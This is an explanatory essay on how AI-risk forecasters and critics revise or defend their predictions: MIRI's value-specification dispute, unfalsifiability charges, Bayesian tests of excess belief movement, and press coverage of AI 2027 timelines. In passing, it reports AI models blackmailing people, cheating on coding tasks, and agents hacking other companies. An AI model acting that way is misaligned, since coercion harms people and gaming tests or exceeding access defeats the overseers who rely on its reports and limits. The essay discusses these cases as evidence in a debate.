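Since a superintelligence picks the plan with the highest rating, it will choose one of the terrible ones. A function that rates plans as well as an ordinary person would might therefore be adequate for today's assistants but disastrous for a superintelligence.

One of MIRI's defenders in the comments compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a stranger and asking them, which is also easy to arrange and also doesn't solve alignment. Another reader answered that a language model could be part of the AI, where it would share the AI's knowledge and keep up with its reasoning. This is an advantage over a phone call, but it doesn't remove the danger that the AI would search for mistakes in the language model's judgments of what is good.

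The charge that MIRI brought in a new test without saying so is mostly wrong. Soares and his colleagues had written about motivation years before GPT-4, so they didn't invent it afterwards as an excuse. But Yudkowsky went too far when he said that MIRI was talking about preferences in every instance. In 2017 Soares had described learning what people value and connecting an AI to the result as two tasks, and called both critical. Bensinger was more candid, writing that MIRI "should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", which is roughly what this section calls motivation. He also suspected that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing.

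By this definition, MIRI didn't move the goalposts, but Barnett still had a fair complaint. MIRI's researchers had described two difficulties, specification and motivation. When specification came to look easier, Yudkowsky and Soares responded by insisting on motivation. They could easily have conceded the point, because someone can think specification has become easier and still expect failure on motivation alone to kill everyone.

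Yudkowsky did announce some updates in the same discussion. He called the rise of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because nobody can see how neural networks reach their answers. He considered the central role of language models a small update in favor. MIRI was also open about its changes of strategy, so the dispute is not about whether it ever admits to changing its mind.

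### What the Annual Review added

LessWrong's Annual Review returned to the dispute about a year later. One reviewer thought Barnett had noticed a real change in views between about 2007 and 2023, and described it as a change "we" had made, partly to make it easier to accept. People on LessWrong used to think that only a superintelligence could extract approximate human values in a convenient form, and that by then it would be too late, but language models later did it. The reviewer suggested that people in middle age tend to forget their own major changes of mind, and suspected themselves of doing the same.

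Yudkowsky had already added a note to his 2007 story explaining what it was meant to show, but the reviewer found that explanation implausible. The note is useful evidence of what he intended, but readers in 2007 had only the story.

In his self-review, Barnett stood by the content of the post but said he had been "too careless with my language". He restated his main point as a claim that people who theorized about AI safety around 2015, especially on LessWrong, commonly expected a general AI to pursue a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually follow the user's intention. He told readers that this wasn't identical to his original claim, so he can't be accused of shifting the goalposts himself. The new version doesn't depend on what MIRI meant, which makes it easier to defend but also means it can't show that MIRI changed its account.

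### Are the warnings unfalsifiable?

Two years later, Barnett made a broader accusation with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), their response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued that nobody can test a theory about deep learning in time if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems.

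Barnett and colleagues also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had repeatedly declared their theories compatible with whatever happened. They wrote that the result was the same whether Yudkowsky and Soares had reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had always been vague. But the two possibilities call for different criticism. Someone who reinterprets a failed claim has made a false prediction and should lose credibility for it, while someone who was always vague made no prediction that evidence could refute and doesn't deserve much credit when events seem to go their way. In 2023 Barnett had argued that MIRI's claim about specification was definite enough for GPT-4 to count against it, so he can't also treat that claim as unfalsifiable.

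One reader of the essay on the EA Forum replied that arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because some dangerous behavior won't appear until AI systems are very capable. A current model may be unable to carry out a deceptive strategy that a person can already describe. This is a good reason not to demand proof from today's systems, but it doesn't explain why a theory about how training works should have no consequences for the systems people are training now.

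Yudkowsky has also argued that it can be easier to predict where a process will end than how it will get there. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say when. But the same theory also predicts that half of a large sample will decay within one minute and three quarters within two. Physicists are confident about the endpoint because they have checked predictions like these. A theory of AI doesn't need to predict the date of a disaster to be testable, but it should imply something about the years before the disaster.

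Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems as some evidence for their theory. In an online appendix to their book, they list six kinds of evidence that AIs have alien drives, including a model that blackmailed people, models that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". If these cases support their theory, a long run of models that never did such things would count against it. So the theory is at least partly testable, and it would be more testable if they said in advance how often they expect such behavior.

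Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices and fit a theory of "human drives" better. This is a strong point against calling the behavior alien, but their own theory has the same weakness they criticize. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people have done almost everything, so nearly any misbehavior will have a human precedent. It would help to know what behavior they would call alien. A reader remarked that the question may matter less than both sides think, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals could be disastrous too.

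A more practical disagreement is about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers will have to align superintelligence on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar range of power in which people can notice problems and fix them. They cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became more controllable as the company found faults and patched them.

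The agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 were more capable than GPT-5 and, at least in this respect, worse behaved. That counts somewhat against the idea that each version will be safer than the last. It doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, because people noticed the problem while they could still respond. But Barnett and colleagues should also say what would change their minds, such as the same fault returning in several successive models after developers thought they had fixed it.

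### Sacks and the rapid takeoff

In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. In his account, the "doomers" had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in different things.

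Some people made the prediction Sacks describes. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected AI to take off suddenly from a small project, and close competition between several large companies is evidence against that version. But Sacks used this evidence to criticize a much wider group. Christiano expected gradual progress and was worried anyway. AI 2027, the best-known recent story of a rapid takeoff, didn't have AI automating research until 2027, so a close race in 2025 couldn't refute it. Sacks wrote that companies shouldn't be able to leapfrog one another if one of them achieves a rapid takeoff. If so, the leapfrogging showed that no takeoff had happened yet, and most of the people he was criticizing would have agreed.

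Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes Sacks adding the caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Fifteen months later, METR concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That speedup is an early sign of the mechanism he thought events had discredited, though it isn't the kind of takeoff he had in mind.

By January 2026, David Sacks was relying more on a different argument. According to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026), he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with willfully abandoning the race for AI dominance. That argument is about whether caution has too many drawbacks, which is a separate question from whether the pessimists' forecasts have failed.

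### Crying wolf and the drug dose

Some critics don't mention any particular forecast. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount warnings about AI because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

Scott Alexander answers this kind of complaint in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor warns against 250 mg, and then against 500 mg. The patient survives those too, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because "we don't know if this dose is safe" was true every time.

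Alexander thinks the same thing happened in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for the largest AI models. As he tells it, opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 FLOP, then 10^24, and now 10^25, and had been wrong each time. He replies that AI will surely become dangerous at some level of ability, that nobody knows which, and that it makes sense to keep checking.

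This is a good defense of people who asked for precautions. The two best-known public statements of 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause and a one-sentence warning about extinction, didn't predict a catastrophe by any date. But asking for precautions too early can also hurt credibility. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict requirements for models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3 three years earlier. The proposal is a reason to trust the group's judgment about thresholds a little less, even though it wasn't a failed prediction.

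Alexander recognizes that the argument can prove too much. He invents a pundit called Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. They win several times and it doesn't happen. People should lose trust in Penny quickly if she gave a 98% chance and slowly if she gave 2%. The same rule can be applied to AI. Suppose a reader starts with equal credence in two theories. One gives each new generation of AI some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other gives it none. Each safe generation then lowers the reader's credence in the dangerous theory:

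| Chance of catastrophe per generation | Credence after 3 safe generations | Credence after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 45% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

When GPT-4 didn't cause a disaster, anyone who had been nearly certain it would should have lost almost everyone's trust, while someone who had put the chance at 2% lost almost no credibility. Readers therefore need to know how confident a person was to judge whether they cried wolf, and many warnings don't include that information.

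The comparison with a drug also assumes that a dangerous dose exists. Alexander can assume this about drugs, since even water is toxic in large enough amounts. He makes it plausible for AI by asking whether AI will still be unable to hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. But someone can believe that AI will become able to help terrorists without believing that a more capable AI would kill everyone. Barnett and his colleagues accept that AI poses real risks but deny that it is likely to cause extinction, and the drug comparison gives them no reason to reconsider.

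Alexander advises readers to start with a curve that shows the risk rising over time, and to treat each warning as a reminder of it. Actuarial tables provide that curve for an old man's chance of dying, but no such tables exist for extinction by AI, and people are arguing about the shape of the curve itself.

### Being "off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts on world politics defend their beliefs when their forecasts fail. Some say that the conditions for their forecast were never met, or that it almost came true. Others say that they only got the timing wrong and the event will still happen.

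Forecasters who say they were off on timing are sometimes right. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a version of this defense when they graded AI 2027 and found that events were behind schedule, but they also measured the delay, used it to calculate new dates that anyone can check in turn, and explained their method.

The defense becomes unfalsifiable when the delay has no limit. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and that if it does, there is a two-thirds chance it will happen before 2030. If 2030 arrives safely, the forecaster can fairly say that the catastrophe may still be coming. But the safe years were evidence, and the forecaster's credence should fall:

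(0.9 × ⅓) ÷ (0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75%

A forecaster who gave dates and still says 90% in 2030 is using the defense without lowering the estimate as it requires. One who never gave dates can stay at 90% forever, because no amount of time counts against the claim. Yudkowsky's reluctance to give timelines may be an honest response to uncertainty, but it also means that his critics would have little to hold him to if a decade passed without catastrophe.

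Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes "a weird time to be an AI doomer", but the safety researchers in it, who were interviewed for MIT Technology Review, were still worried. Whether they were being stubborn depends on what each had forecast. Hinton, for example, had guessed in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so a disappointing year or two wasn't evidence against that forecast.

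People who don't want to give a date for catastrophe can name an earlier sign instead. Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that language models still wouldn't be able to do by 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with an idea like Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He didn't expect the next generation of models to manage this, though he said it was only tangentially a test of the ability he cared about. Another reader who shared much of MIRI's view gave a more practical sign, saying he would revise his view if developers could make models that resist attempts to trick them into misbehaving, without extra filters on inputs or outputs. If either sign appears,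 readers can check whether the person who named it changes their mind or asks for a different sign.

### The same charge against skeptics

People who expect AI to succeed have long accused skeptics of moving the goalposts, because whenever a computer masters something that supposedly required intelligence, someone says it didn't require intelligence after all. The three conditions apply here too, and the charge often fails because the people who dismiss the old test are not the ones who set it. The charge is stronger when one person does both. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he said he used to believe chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He dropped the old test when a machine was about to pass it,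 but he did so openly.

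## How can one tell real updating from selective narration?

Hofstadter dropped his old test openly, but a person can announce every change of mind and still change their mind too often, too late or for bad reasons. An author can also practice *selective narration*, reporting some past errors and changes but leaving out others, so that the account is misleading even if each part is true. Readers can detect poor updating statistically if they have enough forecasts, but to detect selective narration they have to look for what the author left out.

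### The average of future credences

In the earlier example of the programming test, the forecaster's credence of 20% equaled the weighted average of the credences they might hold afterwards. The same is true for any event A and any evidence E, because A can happen only with E or without it:

P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E)

A forecaster who follows Bayes's rule will move to P(A if E) on learning that E is true, and to P(A if not E) on learning that E is false, so the right-hand side is that average.

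A rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next update. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper. They should expect to become more confident, because there is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances this.

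The rule limits how far someone can expect their credence to move. Suppose a person's credence is 5% and they think there is a 60% chance it will later reach at least 10%. Those cases alone would make their expected future credence at least 6%, when it should equal their current 5%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that a credence will double, or more than a 1 in 10 chance that it will grow tenfold.

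### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith wrote the essay partly because he suspected he had broken this rule. In his 2021 report, he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did (5 ÷ 65). He soon realized that he expected to be far more worried than that when he faced such machines, and he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such an increase was less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might justify the change, but he seems more inclined to think that the first number was wrong.

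He blames a gap between what he believed and what felt real. He had long expected language models to improve quickly, yet he was still shaken when he tried the new ones. To show how this goes wrong, he imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that the future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence should already be

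0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% because GPT-6 still feels unreal will probably jump to 50% when they see it, even if it is exactly what they predicted. Carlsmith thought many people were getting more worried with each new model in this way.

The rule is especially strict for extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad estimated the risk at 0.00002%, though he later called even this too generous and doubted that such estimates made sense. Someone with that credence can assign at most a 1 in 50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can assign at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

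Some people can reasonably expect to grow more worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile ahead. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI and thinks it will most likely be safe is in a similar position. But this reasoning doesn't justify a passenger's jump from 8% to 50% when the sign fails to appear.

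Carlsmith also warns against keeping a new estimate low just to make the old one look rational. When a credence has moved suspiciously far, a reader can't tell from the rule which of the two numbers was bad. He advises saying "oops" and adopting the better view.

### Measuring excess movement

A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the same rule limits repeated changes of direction. If someone's credence is 20%, the chance that it rises to 30% is at most 2 in 3, and the chance that it then falls back to 20% is at most 7 in 8. A rational person should therefore give ten such round trips in a row less than a 0.5% chance.

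The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a more general test. It compares two quantities for a series of credences in one event:

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in credence.
- *Uncertainty reduction* is the fall in p(1 − p) from the first credence to the last, where p is the credence. The value of p(1 − p) is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

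For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. To see why, take one revision from p to a new credence r. With a little algebra, the difference between the movement and the uncertainty reduction comes to

(2p − 1) × (p − r)

The forecaster already knows p, and the possible values of r must average to p, so this expression averages to zero. The same is true of every later revision, and therefore of the whole series. *Excess movement* is more change than the reduction in uncertainty can account for. It tends to build up when someone's credence keeps drifting back toward 50%.

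Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, then 40%, 30% and 50%, and the event doesn't happen:

| Revision | Change | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 to 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 to 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total movement | | 0.34 |

The uncertainty fell from 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 to zero, so the excess movement is 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18.

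The forecaster moved about twice as much as the average rational person would, but this proves very little. A rational colleague might say 20% and have no reason to change until the outcome is known. If the event doesn't happen, the movement is 0.04 and the excess is −0.12. If it does happen, the movement is 0.64 and the excess is 0.48. Weighted by the 80% and 20% chances, the excess averages zero, but it is never zero for a single event.

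Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in the working-paper version of their article, calculate how much movement in one series would be suspicious. For a series that starts at 20% and ends when the outcome is known, their formula gives a movement threshold of about 2.2 for 95% confidence. A forecaster would have to swing between 20% and 50% about 24 times to reach it. Too little movement in a single series is never enough to show that someone is updating irrationally. For example, a politician's chances may rise slightly each day that passes without a scandal, and a rational observer's credence would rise with them.

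### Why medians won't do

Most published AI timelines are medians, which are the wrong kind of number for this test. A credence always lies between 0 and 1, so a move from 10% to 90% is large whatever the subject. A five-year shift in a median is drastic for someone who was nearly sure of the date to within a year, but minor for someone like Lifland, whose August 2026 range for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from 2027 to beyond 2070. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of average forecasts can fluctuate by any amount and still be rational if readers don't know how uncertain the forecaster was, and medians have the same problem.

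A few AI forecasters have published suitable probabilities. Cotra raised her credence in transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022, and Redwood Research's Greenblatt raised his in full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. In 2020, Cotra should have given at most a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35) of her credence ever reaching 35%, so her revision was unremarkable. Its movement, the square of the change in probability, was 0.2² = 0.04. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main statistical test only when the total movement in a dataset is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions of that size.

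Those revisions would also have to cover many different events, because forecasters who respond to the same news tend to move together. Each event would need a deadline and a fixed definition. Even Cotra's example doesn't fully meet this standard, since part of her update came from picturing a lower bar for what counts as transformative. A group of forecasters could start recording their credences in a few dozen dated milestones every month now, though they might wait years for a useful answer.

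### What the test found elsewhere

Augenblick and Rabin did have enough data on world politics, with 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 forecasters had made about 291 events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, and 64% of the forecasters had excess movement. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, which suggests a stable habit. Random noise in how people reported their beliefs would produce some excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it.

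Markets did better. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement in the odds on sports events exceeded uncertainty reduction by about 5%, or by only about 1% when the smallest bets were excluded. The win probabilities from a baseball website's formula moved about 7% too little.

These forecasters weren't AI researchers, and the study's organizers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. If AI forecasters have the same habit, one cause could be reacting too strongly to minor news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore overreact to every benchmark score and underreact to a real turning point. The two errors would partly cancel out in a total, so the forecaster might pass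 the test while making both.

### The errors nobody mentions

Someone who ignores evidence altogether can also pass because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, their credences look just like those of a rational person who never saw it. A researcher who overlooked ten warnings but responded sensibly to everything else would therefore pass.

The test also depends on having every credence. Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 60% and back to 20%, and the event doesn't happen. The movement is 0.36 and the excess is 0.20. If the forecaster later leaves out the 60%, the movement falls to 0.04 and the excess to −0.12, which makes a volatile forecaster look unusually steady.

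Most retrospectives contain few numbers, which makes omissions harder to notice. Suppose a researcher made ten errors in five years, overestimating the danger from AI in six and underestimating it in four. Her retrospective describes two: she didn't expect chatbots to improve so quickly, and she trusted a company that later broke its word. Many of her readers made the same mistakes, so they sympathize. She leaves out the other eight, including her wrong prediction of a disaster in 2024 and her dismissal of a colleague as naive when the colleague was right.

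An archive check would confirm both admissions. But readers will conclude from them that she tends to underestimate the danger, although in her full record she has overestimated it more often. They may then take her next warning more seriously as a result.

To detect selective narration, a reader has to start from what the researcher originally wrote, not from what she later admitted. One way is to choose a period, list every checkable claim she made in it, and only then see which errors she has acknowledged. The overlap between the errors found and the errors admitted gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose a researcher has admitted two errors, and a critic finds five, including one of those two. The critic found half of the admitted errors, so he may have found about half of all her errors, which would make the total ten. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. It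 will also tend to be too low if well-known errors are likely to appear on both lists.

### Signs of a real update

Few readers will go to that much trouble, but some signs are visible in the statement itself or close to it:

- The author names a cause that others can check. When Greenblatt lengthened his timelines in 2025, he pointed to the missing jump in progress, and also gave the best argument for moving the other way, which was that a steady trend made full automation by 2033 more likely.
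- The author acts differently. Cotra expected that the biggest effect of her shorter timelines would be to make her "more forceful and less sheepish" when recruiting people.
- The admission helps a rival. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky linked to an exchange on Twitter in which he had conceded at once that Open Philanthropy was right and he was wrong.
- The correction appears on the original page. Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that 5% now seemed too low.
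- The author said beforehand what would change their mind. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a response to Carlsmith, lists predictions for the following year or so and how the author should update if they fail.

An admission that helps a rival is probably the hardest to fake, because it gives an opponent something to quote. But Yudkowsky chose his own example of such an admission to show that he could concede, and said it wasn't easy to find others. A real update can also lack an expected sign, such as a change in plans. Cotra's career plans barely changed because her work looked at least as valuable on the new timelines as on the old ones.

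Counting evidence in only one direction is a bad sign. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say offhandedly, in 2018, that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. A person with that policy can report every update honestly and still end up more worried whatever happens.

### Did Cotra and Carlsmith follow the crowd?

Some people suspect that Cotra and Carlsmith changed their estimates mainly because opinion around them was changing. Both became more alarmed when many of their friends and colleagues did.

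In her 2022 post on why her timelines had shortened, Cotra acknowledged that she might have ended up near the median of the people she saw most. She lists her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first four are new ways of thinking about the problem rather than new events. She thanks colleagues for raising or discussing three of these four. Most of her social circle had accepted short timelines at a gut level. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, though she thought almost everyone outside that circle would have said the opposite. She also noticed that she wasn't as curious about those outsiders' objections as she ought to be.

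She also felt an opposing pressure to move slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. Nobody can measure either pressure, so we can't tell from them whether she moved too far or not far enough.

A complicated model leaves room for social influence because its builder can adjust so many inputs. Kokotajlo recalled changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that the model had changed his intuitions. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this as long as the model helped refine those intuitions.

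Colleagues may change their views in the same direction because they are copying one another or, more innocently, because they saw the same evidence. Both explanations predict that Cotra and Carlsmith would move in the same direction as their friends, so the direction alone can't help readers choose between them.

Other details count somewhat against simple conformity. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered thinking at the time that Carlsmith's low estimate was silly, and believed that most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants had higher estimates. If so, Carlsmith's original 5% wasn't an attempt to fit in with them, though his later increase could have been. Cotra's new median of 2040 was 20 years earlier than the one Karnofsky had published nine months before, so she evidently wasn't just copying her organization's leadership, but she could still have been following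 her friends.

Distance from that social circle didn't guarantee better forecasts either. Cotra's report projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. According to another commenter, *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other subjects, predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have signaled to such forecasters which answers it wanted. The commenter replied that if the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted faster progress.

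Sincere people can also go too far together without any wish to conform. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast view of AI progress a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if that view is right. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. The forecaster then hears that two colleagues have become more confident too. If they were reacting to the same evidence, this adds nothing, but a forecaster who treats each as a new, equally strong piece of evidence will multiply the odds by three twice more:

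(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ÷ 4, or about 87%

Everyone in such a group could truthfully name the evidence that moved them and still end up far too confident. They could reduce this danger by writing down their estimates before comparing them, as the participants in Ord's 2017 exercise did. If they then recorded a second estimate after seeing one another's numbers and a third after hearing the reasons, they could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing what the others believed.

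## How do readers, reporters and funders use these statements?

Most people who hear that a forecaster has changed their mind never read the forecaster's explanation. They see a headline or a friend's summary, and some change their own views because of it.

### A delayed doomsday

The AI Futures Project released its new timelines model on 31 December 2025. A week later, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers followed. On 27 January AI Futures Project published a list of what they had got wrong:

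| Error | Guardian | Independent | Washington Post | Inc. | Daily Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Compared an old modal year with newer medians or median-based dates | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Presented Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |

The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's story, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for autonomous coding, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. But the authors had thought 2027 the most likely year, while the later dates came from the model's website, which then showed results for Lifland's parameters. Lifland expects AGI later than Kokotajlo, the only author the story named.

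Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved only to about 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo still gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The dates on the website also came from running the model with every input set to its median, and the result can differ a lot from the median of all the model's simulations. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so setting both to their medians gives two years. But the chance that both stages are quick is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the median for the whole project is eleven years. Lifland gave AXRP a real example of how medians can mislead. His medians for Automated Coder and AGI were three years apart, yet his median for the time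 between them was only about 1.25 years.

The first error in the table is the weakest criticism, at least of the Guardian, because the newspaper said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The authors accepted some responsibility for the second error, calling the comparison wrong but "tricky" because they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. On the third, they pointed out that the website had clearly labeled the parameters as Lifland's, but they still changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

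Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already tried to prevent the confusion about *AI 2027*. When it came out, Astral Codex Ten's introduction was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025, six weeks before the Guardian's story, they added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. After the stories appeared, they emailed the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

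### The move in the other direction

The January headlines were about a small change in Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, which by the project's own record moved about half a year later between November 2025 and January 2026. In April it moved a year and a half earlier, and no large news outlet seems to have reported that. One of the few articles about it was *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), on a small website called AI Productivity.

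A forecaster who retreats from predicting doom probably makes a better news story than a quarterly forecast update. *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, published by the trade site eWeek in January 2026, called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, titled his response *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. The revision was to a forecaster's median estimate, which has no official status, and it didn't rule out the original date.

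The January version was still circulating after the forecasts it described had changed. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The Guardian had given 2034 as a date for superintelligence, not AGI. By October, Kokotajlo's team had already shortened its timelines twice, and it shortened them again within a month.

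Careful commentators had trouble keeping up too. The podcaster Rob Wiblin spent the winter preparing an explanation of why timelines had lengthened, but the mood reversed just as he was finishing it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says it might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He also cites an index of AI performance across 40 benchmarks, which had been rising two to three times faster than before since September 2024 and didn't slow down during the pessimism of late 2025. Readers who followed that index would have had less reason to change their minds that winter than readers who followed other people's updates.

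### The argument over the title

In the December 2025 discussion of Open Philanthropy's record, Yudkowsky criticized the name "AI 2027". He thought the authors were "pretending to be a prophet", and that they had gained attention in the short term by sacrificing credibility they would need when 2027 came. He also thought more cooperative people would suffer for it. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect.

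Kokotajlo was surprised and replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on, before the scenario had a title, and would probably have chosen a different title if Yudkowsky had objected. Kokotajlo had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Lifland added that the website had clearly presented the scenario as a plausible story, not a confident prediction.

Others defended the title. One commenter argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they are wrong. Another thought the year would hardly matter. This commenter expected that nobody would hold the title against its authors if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism if it isn't.

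This second defense doesn't address the problem with putting any year in the title, right or wrong. Reporters treated the year as the team's forecast and compared every later number with it. "AI 2029" would have had the same problem, but Kokotajlo's preferred title wouldn't have. Lifland told AXRP that the name made people focus on timelines more than the team expected. He still thought the effect was good overall, because many readers began to take seriously the possibility that AGI could arrive soon.

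In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues again put 2027 in a headline, publishing an update whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They were less certain than the title suggests, so if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, readers may again remember a firmer prediction than the team made.

### Evidence about evidence

A published update is evidence that someone has seen or thought of something relevant, and of roughly what they concluded from it. How much it should change a reader's view depends mostly on whether the reader already knew what prompted it.

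METR's November assessment gave outsiders new information because it drew on evidence they couldn't see. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines five days later, it named METR's report as the biggest single reason. The team had usefully worked out what METR's estimate implied, but it had not done its own investigation inside Anthropic. Readers who had already changed their views because of METR's report should have adjusted them further only in response to the team's analysis.

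AI Futures Project treated other people's opinions as evidence in its April update. Some researchers at AI companies expected automated coding even sooner than the team did, and the team counted this slightly in favor of short timelines. It argued that if nobody at those companies had thought automated coding possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. Counting these researchers' views is reasonable because they often see models before the public does, but they may also be too optimistic about their own work. The team gave their views little weight, noting that many other researchers had longer timelines.

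### Five updates and one benchmark

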